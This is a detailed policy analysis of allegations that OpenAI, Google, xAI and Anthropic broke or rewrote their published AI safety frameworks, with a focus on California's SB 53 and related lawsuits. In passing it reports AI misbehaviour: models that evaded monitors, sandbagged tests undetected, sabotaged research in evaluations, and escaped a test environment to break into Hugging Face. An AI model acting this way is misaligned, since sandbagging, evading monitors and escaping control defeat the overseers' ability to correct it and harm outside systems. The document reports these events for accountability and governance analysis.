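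The request is reasonable for the three who were still at OpenAI, because California has special procedures for approving a charity's deals when its directors have a financial interest in them. Including Sutskever makes less sense, because he had left two years earlier. The investments do not show that OpenAI overpaid or skipped the required approvals, but the documents would help establish whether it did.

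## The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI under California's SB 53

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The state's attorney general can seek fines from OpenAI if it breaks its own. In February 2026 and again in September, The Midas Project, one of the watchdogs OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025, accused the company of violating the law.

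### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. OpenAI accepts that the law applies to it.

Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things:

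- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

The framework has to address ten subjects, including the company's risk thresholds, its safeguards, and the dangers of using its models internally. The company decides what to promise on each subject. It can also revise the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

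A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarize the company's catastrophic-risk assessments under its framework, their results, and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. This exemption applies only to the ban on misleading statements, so a company that fails to follow its framework has violated SB 53 even if it sincerely believed it was complying.

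Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each.

### Why no one has to be deceived

Under SB 53, the attorney general has to prove what a company's safety framework required and that the company did not do it, but not that anyone read the framework, relied on it or suffered harm. The company can face a penalty for its first violation. Under Section 5, a company accused of breaking a safety promise can answer that consumers never read its framework, or that it meant the promise and later changed its plans, but neither answer works against the same accusation under SB 53.

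The state is at one disadvantage under SB 53, which has no equivalent of the FTC's rule that sellers are responsible for ambiguous claims. A court would have to decide what an unclear commitment meant, and the company that wrote it could argue for the narrower meaning. OpenAI argued for a narrower reading of its own commitment five weeks after the law took effect.

### February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex

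On February 5, OpenAI published its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a new model that writes software. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. It had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests. In one of them, a set of attacks on simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was capable enough for a High rating, but was applying the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that possibility.

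OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model rated High in cybersecurity to have security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers, and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment." The misalignment safeguards are meant to stop the model itself from causing harm, for example by deceiving its developers or getting around their controls.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the allegation on February 10, along with OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

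Strictly, the requirement depends on how OpenAI used the model internally, not on its public release. The framework does not define "large-scale", but OpenAI described a system that monitored all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, which suggests that employees used the model widely.

OpenAI came close to conceding in the system card that it lacked the safeguards. It wrote that its monitoring examined the model's internal activity only afterward, and so did not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report," the internal document in which OpenAI explains why its protections are sufficient. The main dispute was therefore whether the framework required these safeguards for this model.

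| Point | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex system card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When misalignment safeguards are necessary | High cybersecurity capability and "large-scale internal deployment" | High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Role of autonomy | Part of the description of the risk, and one possible way to satisfy the requirement | A condition that must be met before the requirement applies |
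| Evidence that a model lacks autonomy | Evaluations that "show the model cannot act autonomously" | Proxy tests, because OpenAI had no "robust evaluations" |
| Oversight of the model | Should detect harmful actions and prevent them | Reviews actions after they happen |

### Was the wording ambiguous?

OpenAI wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. The wording could be read as requiring the safeguards for every internal deployment of a model with a High cybersecurity rating. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, meaning they could carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

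The framework gives this interpretation some support. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the same table row as the requirement, in the column describing the risk. OpenAI explains there that a model with both hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past the company's technical restrictions and monitoring. This is the most obvious reason in that row for wanting misalignment safeguards, so OpenAI may well have had only autonomous models in mind. OpenAI also labeled the column of requirements "guidelines."

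However, the requirement does not mention autonomy. OpenAI included other conditions in that column, limiting one set of safeguards to external deployment and the other to large-scale internal deployment. It could have added autonomy in the same way.

The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy also counts against OpenAI. It lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response if the model is also rated High or Critical in any major risk category. The cybersecurity requirement would add little to that entry if it already depended on autonomy.

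The other is an appendix in which OpenAI lists five claims it could use to show that the risk from a misaligned model is low enough. One is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. This is the best evidence against OpenAI's interpretation, because it makes a lack of autonomy a way to satisfy the requirement rather than a reason to ignore it. OpenAI could have tried to comply by documenting evaluations that showed GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. The appendix describes its examples as illustrative, so other evidence might have been acceptable, but OpenAI would still have had to show that the risk was low enough.

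Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan." After reading the documents, he added, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion.

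Some of these critics had reasons to be hostile. Calvin's group had supported SB 53, and OpenAI had subpoenaed him personally. Gallagher's essay draws on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies. But the framework is public, so readers can check the critics' argument without having to trust them. Their interpretation is better than OpenAI's, although the risk column makes OpenAI's more plausible than Calvin allowed.

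The Midas Project also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This is a strong point because SB 53 would have let OpenAI do so easily, by publishing a revised framework with a short justification. Instead, OpenAI stated its intended meaning in the system card and promised to make it more explicit in future versions. Outsiders can hardly use the published text to check what a company does if they have to accept its unpublished intentions. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the potential violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is."

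OpenAI's explanation would help it more against an accusation of making a misleading statement. In the system card's introduction, the company wrote that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards," which a reader could reasonably take to mean all of them. But OpenAI disclosed its narrower interpretation later in the same document, so it would have a good chance of qualifying for the good-faith exception.

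### Did the model lack long-range autonomy?

Even under OpenAI's interpretation, its defense works only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" this ability in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed the finding. Those experts included the Safety Advisory Group, the panel of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework.

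OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and no settled threshold for it. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks using a computer's command line. A low score on such a test does not show that a model could not carry out a long attack, though it may be reassuring.

The other evidence in the system card is mixed, but the model's failures support OpenAI. The model failed three of the 15 simulated attacks, including one that required it to evade a network's defenses. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that it solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multistage cyber operations.

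However, OpenAI itself wrote that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy." The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

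Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models. It warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm, which bears directly on OpenAI's defense. Apollo's tests were short, used a simple simulated setting, and explicitly instructed the model to sabotage another model. Apollo also found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely deceived anyone covertly.

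OpenAI's two ratings are also hard to reconcile. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating complete cyberattacks against reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI wrote that it could not rule this out. But it defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. If OpenAI could not rule out automated cyberattacks, it is difficult to see how proxy tests could make it confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI was uncertain about both abilities but took a precaution only for hacking.

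The two abilities are not identical. A model could also earn a High rating by automatically finding and exploiting important security flaws without carrying out a complete attack. Long-range autonomy includes tricking people when an attack requires it. OpenAI might have had good reasons for treating the two differently, but it did not explain them in the system card.

None of this shows that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous to use inside OpenAI, and the company's monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave. Under SB 53, however, a company violates its framework if it omits a safeguard it promised, even if nothing goes wrong.

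The state would also have to prove that the Preparedness Framework was the document that bound OpenAI under SB 53 in February. Nolan's article treats it as the binding document and reports no objection from OpenAI on this point. Three months later, OpenAI published a different document to comply with SB 53.

### The new framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the company's framework under SB 53. OpenAI also uses the document to meet the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still has the Preparedness Framework, but describes it as the company's own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires.

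Since then, OpenAI has been able to argue that breaking the Preparedness Framework does not violate SB 53. This matters because the new document does not repeat the commitment at the center of the February dispute, which required misalignment safeguards at a particular rating. Instead, OpenAI promises to use "appropriate safety mitigations" and not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Those promises leave far more to the company's judgment.

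The new framework names four categories of risk and describes tiers of severity for three of them. Some of the tiers nearly match ratings in the Preparedness Framework.

| Risk category | Tiers | Closest match in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | Cybersecurity; tiers 2 and 3 closely follow its High and Critical ratings |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Biological and chemical; tiers 2 and 3 closely follow High and Critical |
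| Harmful manipulation, such as election interference | None | None |
| Loss of control | Three, which OpenAI calls mostly "exploratory" | AI self-improvement, which covers only part of the risk |

### September 2026: the missing risk tiers

On September 14, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three more times, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini found no risk tiers in the system card for any of these releases.

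The system cards do contain ratings, but these come from the older framework. The preview and full-release versions of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) both rate the models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below High for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level. By September 29, OpenAI had logged six changes to the Astra card, four of them after the Midas Project's accusation, but none added a risk tier.

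Forlini's claim that no section of the cards corresponds to any of the four categories is too strong. A High or Critical rating for cybersecurity corresponds closely to a tier in the new framework. A reader with both documents could infer that GPT-5.6 probably belongs in tier 2 for cyber offense and Astra in tier 3. The main thing OpenAI left out for this category was the tier label. The same is true of the biological and chemical ratings it published for GPT-5.6.

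OpenAI also promised less in the framework than Forlini describes. Forlini describes a promise to assign each new model a tier in all four categories, but OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable." It set no tiers for harmful manipulation, so it had none to assign. It promised to publish "details of these assessments" when it launches a model, but did not expressly promise to publish the tier. OpenAI could also point out that California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include harmful manipulation.

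The allegation is much stronger for loss of control. OpenAI wrote in the new framework that it currently estimates how likely and how severe this risk is, and set out three tiers for doing so. SB 53 separately requires the company to summarize the results of the catastrophic-risk assessments it conducts under its framework. OpenAI therefore either assessed Astra for loss of control and should have published a summary of the result, or did not assess it and failed to follow the framework. The older ratings don't cover this risk because, as the Midas Project pointed out, the Preparedness Framework has no loss-of-control category.

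OpenAI's best answer to the allegation would be that it published the results without calling them a loss-of-control assessment. The Astra card contains much relevant evidence. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6's flagship version. But Astra was better at controlling what it revealed in its written reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks.

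If OpenAI had assigned a tier, readers would know what it concluded from this evidence. Tier 2 for loss of control describes a model that can do sustained work at the level of a human expert and reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning. Tier 3 describes a model so capable and stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably rule out an escape from human control. Astra's results do not obviously place it in either tier, and readers cannot tell whether OpenAI thought they did. A court might still accept test results as the "results" that SB 53 requires, since the law does not mention tiers.

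OpenAI did not make that argument in its reply to Forlini. It again said it was confident of its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements." SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so OpenAI cannot treat the newer one only as a description of what it already does, as this wording suggests. OpenAI also did not explain in the reply why the system cards contain no loss-of-control tier.

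Johnston told Forlini that the law lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow those rules. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises. The February allegation was strong because OpenAI had specified a particular safeguard and when it would use it, while the September allegation is weaker because the newer framework contains more qualifications. Gallagher argues that even an independent audit would achieve little if companies can write standards that are easy to pass, and notes that Anthropic has also published a separate, thinner framework to satisfy SB 53. Gallagher also reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball disagrees and considers the law's lack of detailed rules a strength, because AI is changing too fast for legislators to set the best standards.

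### The largest possible fine

If a court agreed that OpenAI had committed three violations in its 2026 releases and imposed the maximum fine for each, the company would pay $3 million. That is about 0.0004% of OpenAI's valuation, which Gallagher puts at $730 billion, and is equivalent to 41 cents for a person with $100,000. A fourth violation, for GPT-5.3-Codex, would raise the total to $4 million.

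SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so the number is open to argument. OpenAI could argue that the GPT-5.6 preview should not count, because the company initially gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and the law does not treat sharing a model mainly for evaluation as a deployment. Excluding the preview would reduce the maximum penalty for the September allegation to $2 million. The state could instead try to count each missing category separately. Three releases with four categories each would make 12 violations and a maximum penalty of $12 million, although the four categories include harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI had no tiers. Even $12 million would be less than 0.002% of the company's value.

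The penalty would probably be lower than the $1 million limit, since the amount depends on severity and a missing label is not the most serious kind of violation. Gallagher rightly concludes that the limit is little financial deterrent to companies of this size. But a court ruling that OpenAI had ignored its own safety rules might worry its customers and investors more than the fine would.

SB 53 leaves the state's other legal powers intact, and these could be more expensive for OpenAI. At the UCL's maximum of $2,500 per violation, 1,200 violations would total $3 million. OpenAI has so many users that it could quickly exceed that number if a court counted each misled user as a separate violation. The state can also seek an injunction under the UCL, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines when a company breaks its framework. To count misled users, however, the state would have to show that OpenAI's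 statements were likely to mislead the public, which SB 53 does not require.

### Published, but apparently not filed

The Midas Project appears to have published both allegations without filing a formal complaint about either. Nolan's February article describes only allegations and discusses what penalties could follow "if an investigation is opened," although its statement that "the case" might become the first test of the new law could suggest that a legal proceeding had begun. Forlini called the September accusation a "new analysis." Neither reporter mentioned a submission to the attorney general, and neither did Gallagher, who had access to the Midas Project's own records.

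SB 53 gives watchdog groups no special way to report that a developer has violated its safety framework. Members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the term covers events such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. A missing safeguard or risk tier does not qualify by itself. The law protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report violations to the attorney general. Everyone else has to use the state's ordinary complaint channels.

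A formal complaint would have had little legal effect, since the attorney general can investigate without one. But it would have given the Midas Project a dated request to cite if the state did nothing. CAIDP had such a request when it confronted the FTC about its silence.

When Nolan asked about the February allegation, the attorney general's office said it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state," including those on AI safety. It would not confirm or deny any investigation. The state has announced no penalties against OpenAI over either allegation.

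The dispute over misalignment safeguards resumed in July, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards for large-scale internal use. By September, OpenAI had adopted much stronger safeguards for Astra, including monitoring that alerts employees who can stop the model's work. OpenAI wrote that its framework required safeguards for internal use because of Astra's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously." That is consistent with its February interpretation but does not settle the dispute, because a Critical rating requires safeguards during development anyway.

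California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, the state's Attorney General announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state accused the company of stonewalling its investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). This confirms that California had been investigating the hacks, but not that it had looked into the Midas Project's allegations. The first page of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance law, but not SB 53.

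## Safety commitments at Google, xAI and Anthropic that watchdogs say were broken or rewritten

Besides OpenAI, the Midas Project accuses Google, xAI and Anthropic of disregarding their own safety rules. The group records changes to AI companies' safety policies, and what it considers violations of them, on a public dashboard called Watchtower. Its cases against these three companies vary considerably in strength. xAI released a model that failed a numerical test in its framework, Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise, and Google's only lapse may have been publishing its test results a week late.

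### How Watchtower works

An earlier, narrower tracker from the same group covered a promise that sixteen AI companies made to governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to adopt frameworks with risk thresholds and follow them. The Midas Project (2025) graded the companies in February 2025 and found that most, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept it.

Watchtower covers what companies do after they publish a framework. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, sorts Watchtower's recent cases into those where companies evaded, ignored or changed their rules. The group compares a framework with later versions or with what the company disclosed about a new model. In Google's case, it also questioned the company. Anyone can repeat these checks, but they catch only what companies disclose. The Midas Project could tell that xAI's model had failed the test because xAI published the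 score.

### Google: a new model behind an old name

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind promises a risk assessment when it first releases a new frontier model and another for any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance."

On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published no safety results with it. The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because Gemini 3 Pro already had a Deep Think mode that should have scored higher than its ordinary mode. Still, Google lists reasoning among the abilities it measures when deciding whether to reassess a model, and an increase this large seems material.

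A Google spokesperson told Gallagher that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the risk evaluation of that model applied. This explanation seemed reasonable because the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) had described Deep Think as an optional setting of that model. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, also thought the critics were missing the point. He argued that anyone willing to pay for enough computing power could already get such results from existing models, so companies should test every model at high levels of spending from the start.

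But the updated Deep Think ran on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released a week later. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports this and Brown's argument, and quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, giving the new model's own ARC-AGI-2 score as 77.1%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the new model rather than from extra thinking time, and the old evaluation was a poor substitute for a new one.

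Google corrected its first statement, saying it had run additional safety evaluations that confirmed the update was safe to launch, though it maintained that its framework had not required them. The results it then published in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) were mostly reassuring. Google had concentrated on Deep Think mode and found that the model reached none of its critical capability levels, the points at which Google considers a model capable of severe harm without safeguards. The model did reach the early-warning threshold for hacking, as Gemini 3 Pro had. After accounting for cost, Google found that Deep Think mode was considerably worse at hacking than the ordinary mode.

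Google had promised to assess such a model, but not to publish the results at release. In the framework, it says only that it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated risk to the public. Whether Google kept its promise depends on whether it ran the tests before February 12, but it gives no test dates in the model card.

SB 53 may have been stricter than Google's framework here, because the law requires a transparency report at release. If subscribers were using Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 12, Google arguably published that report a week late. Gallagher does not make this argument, but it is easier to prove than the claim that Google skipped an assessment. The spokesperson's first answer might also count as a misleading statement under SB 53, although Google could argue that it acted in good faith because it corrected the error.

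In August 2025, British lawmakers published an open letter calling Google's delay in releasing a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro "a troubling breach of trust." Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

### xAI: a limit of 50% and a score of 71.9%

xAI made a promise that was unusually easy to check. In the Risk Management Framework that xAI (2025) published on August 20, 2025, the company's criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK. The test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie, and counts how often the model contradicts its own apparent beliefs. Six days later, in the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI reported a dishonesty rate of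 71.9% for a model it was releasing.

xAI explained that it had built Grok Code Fast 1 for programming and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result raised no serious concerns. The model was also weaker than Grok 4, xAI's main model, on every dangerous ability the company tested. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible for the score, because it taught the model to answer any request that was not clearly an attempt to do something prohibited. That is plausible. A model that goes along with a harmless request to play a part may look dishonest on MASK without being inclined to deceive its users.

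These are good reasons to set a different limit for coding models, but xAI's framework contains no exception for them, and xAI did not mention the 50% limit in the model card. xAI did acknowledge in the card that customers could use Grok Code Fast 1 for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running the same tests as for Grok 4. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do.

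xAI could have relied on another passage in the framework, where it wrote that the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. But its example was a limited release to trusted parties, whereas it offered Grok Code Fast 1 to customers through its programming interface and outside partners. It also did not claim in the model card to have weighed the benefits.

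The coding explanation may not cover every case. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalog page for another xAI model, lists a MASK dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without it. If customers could turn reasoning off, xAI also exceeded its limit with a model that was not specifically for coding.

A high MASK score does not show that the model was dangerous. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful aims of its own. On that view, xAI broke a rule that was never likely to protect against the worst risks. Microsoft had broader concerns. Its *Grok Code Fast 1* says the company's own review found the model less safe than others it had evaluated and sold directly through its cloud service.

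Of the three companies, xAI most clearly broke a definite promise. But SB 53 was not yet in force, so a complaint would have had to rely on general consumer-protection law. A complainant could have argued that xAI's criterion described its current practice and was false within a week, so the company could not respond that it had later changed its policy. The complainant would still have had to show that the criterion was likely to mislead customers. Few programmers choose a coding tool by reading a risk framework, and those who also read the model card would have seen the score.

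xAI (2025) kept the 50% limit in a new framework that December, which it wrote to comply with SB 53. From January 1, 2026, California could therefore have enforced the limit for any xAI model large enough to fall under the law. The new framework's criterion was "maintaining" a rate below one in two, so the state might even have argued that continuing to offer an older model that failed the test was a violation. By then xAI had also released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but evidently means dishonesty, since she puts it just below the limit.

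The framework that xAI (2026) adopted on June 30, 2026 no longer includes the limit, and the company now decides whether a risk is acceptable by an "overall judgment" of the evidence. Two weeks later, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67% in the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and described the figure as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result." This rate is not comparable with the earlier 71.9%, because xAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-playing no longer counts as lying.

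### Anthropic: withdrawing the pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to define levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes this commitment and its replacement. Gallagher considers the old policy the strongest safety commitment any leading AI company had made.

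Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher says it is much thinner than the scaling policy and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of the scaling policy, which no longer contains the pledge to pause.

Anthropic's main public argument was that a careful developer that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace while the careful one fell behind (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

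Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a subtler reason for the change. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting they had them could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. This is the best argument for the change, because a pledge can make a company less safe if it gives the people who test its models a reason to overlook dangerous abilities.

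Competition is a weaker excuse, because a pledge to pause matters most when rivals keep going, and Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that they might. Researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

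Whether Anthropic broke its commitment depends on what it promised. If it promised to pause under certain conditions while the policy was in force, it broke the promise only if those conditions arose and it did not pause. Gallagher does not identify a model that Anthropic developed or released in violation of the old policy. If people reasonably understood the promise as permanent, dropping it was itself the breach. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and had revised it several times before, which favors the first reading, though a pledge to pause is of little use if the company can cancel it just before it applies.

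Anthropic presents the less detailed document, not the scaling policy, as how it complies with SB 53, so the law does not settle the question. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need separate compliance documents, and notes that Google has not created one. Google's more detailed promises are therefore probably easier for California to enforce.

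### Why changing a promise is safer than breaking it

A deception case depends on what people were likely to believe when they acted on a company's claim. On August 26, 2025, someone who had read xAI's framework would have wrongly believed that the company did not deploy models with dishonesty rates above 50%. Someone who read Anthropic's policy on February 24, 2026, would have learned that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic also keeps earlier versions on its website, with marked-up copies showing many of the changes. The change may anger people, but the new policy does not mislead them about what the company now promises.

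A complainant could still allege that Anthropic never meant to keep the old pledge. Karnofsky's account is evidence against that, since a promise nobody took seriously would not have created so much pressure. A business customer that signed a long contract because of the pledge would have a better case, but would have to show that the pledge mattered to its decision. An unfairness claim would not require a broken promise, but it would require substantial injury, and the harm from not pausing is speculative.

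The order of events also matters. xAI removed its limit ten months after releasing a model that exceeded it, which does not make the earlier statement true. Anthropic changed its policy before its commitment was tested. Consumer-protection law therefore treats a company better if it drops a promise before that point. SB 53 similarly lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification.

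Nobody is known to have taken any of the three cases to the FTC or a state attorney general. The British lawmakers addressed Google, and the Midas Project published its findings. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits went to court rather than to a regulator, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business includes xAI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with AI agents breaking into outside systems rather than with these policies.

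xAI would have been the easiest target for a complaint, since a group needed only two documents from the company's own website. But the likely remedy was small. A regulator might have told xAI to follow its limit or stop advertising it, and xAI later dropped the limit anyway.

### Who should write the standards?

Gallagher concludes from these cases that the law needs to set minimum standards for the contents of safety frameworks, require independent checks on whether companies follow them, and make the frameworks harder to weaken. She does not think checks alone would be enough, because she expects an auditor would find Anthropic in compliance with its thinner framework.

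Her model is financial accounting, in which an expert nonprofit supervised by a federal regulator, not the companies themselves, writes the rules that auditors apply to American companies. For AI, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that the government define the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits. He compares AI with vacuum cleaners, whose batteries undergo independent safety tests before sale. AVERI does not plan to conduct audits itself, and Brundage expects accounting and testing firms or startups to do so, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

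Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has worked in the White House science office, thinks prescriptive rules would be premature while AI is changing so fast, and wants technologists to lead instead. The history of xAI's limit, "below 50% on MASK," supports his view. If legislators had written that limit into law in 2025, they would have chosen a test that critics thought nearly irrelevant to the worst risks and that xAI regraded within a year.

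But Ball's argument is about who should choose the technical standards, and much of what went wrong in these cases was not technical. Even before anyone agrees on the right statutory thresholds, an independent auditor could find out which model Google was running on February 12 and when Google had tested it, or ask xAI why it had released a model that failed the company's own test.

They would not stop a company from writing easier rules, which is why the Anthropic case is the hardest for either side. Gallagher and Anthropic largely agree that the cause was a pledge to pause that applied to Anthropic but not to its rivals. A common minimum would solve that problem, but legislators have been reluctant to impose one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry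 practice became law.

The White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan went further by introducing the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of the most advanced AI in the Commerce Department, according to MINT Research (2026). Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has also asked for a federal standards body modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. The body would update its tests regularly, which partly answers Ball's objection that fixed rules would soon be out of date.

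## Florida and California sue OpenAI over its safety statements

By June 2026, advocacy groups had been asking regulators for more than three years to decide whether OpenAI's safety claims were deceptive, and no regulator had publicly answered. Florida took the question to court on June 1, suing mainly over what OpenAI had told the public about ChatGPT. California sued on November 16 over what the company had said about testing and monitoring its models, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

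### Florida's ten counts

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, investigated OpenAI for less than eight weeks before suing. Fabbro (2026), in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, quotes his April 9 post on X, in which he blamed OpenAI for activities that had "hurt kids" and facilitated a mass shooting at Florida State University.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. It contains ten counts, or separate legal claims:

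- four under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, for unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices and for collecting children's data;
- four for negligence and defective products;
- one for fraudulent misrepresentation, against OpenAI but not Altman;
- one for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms the community or public health.

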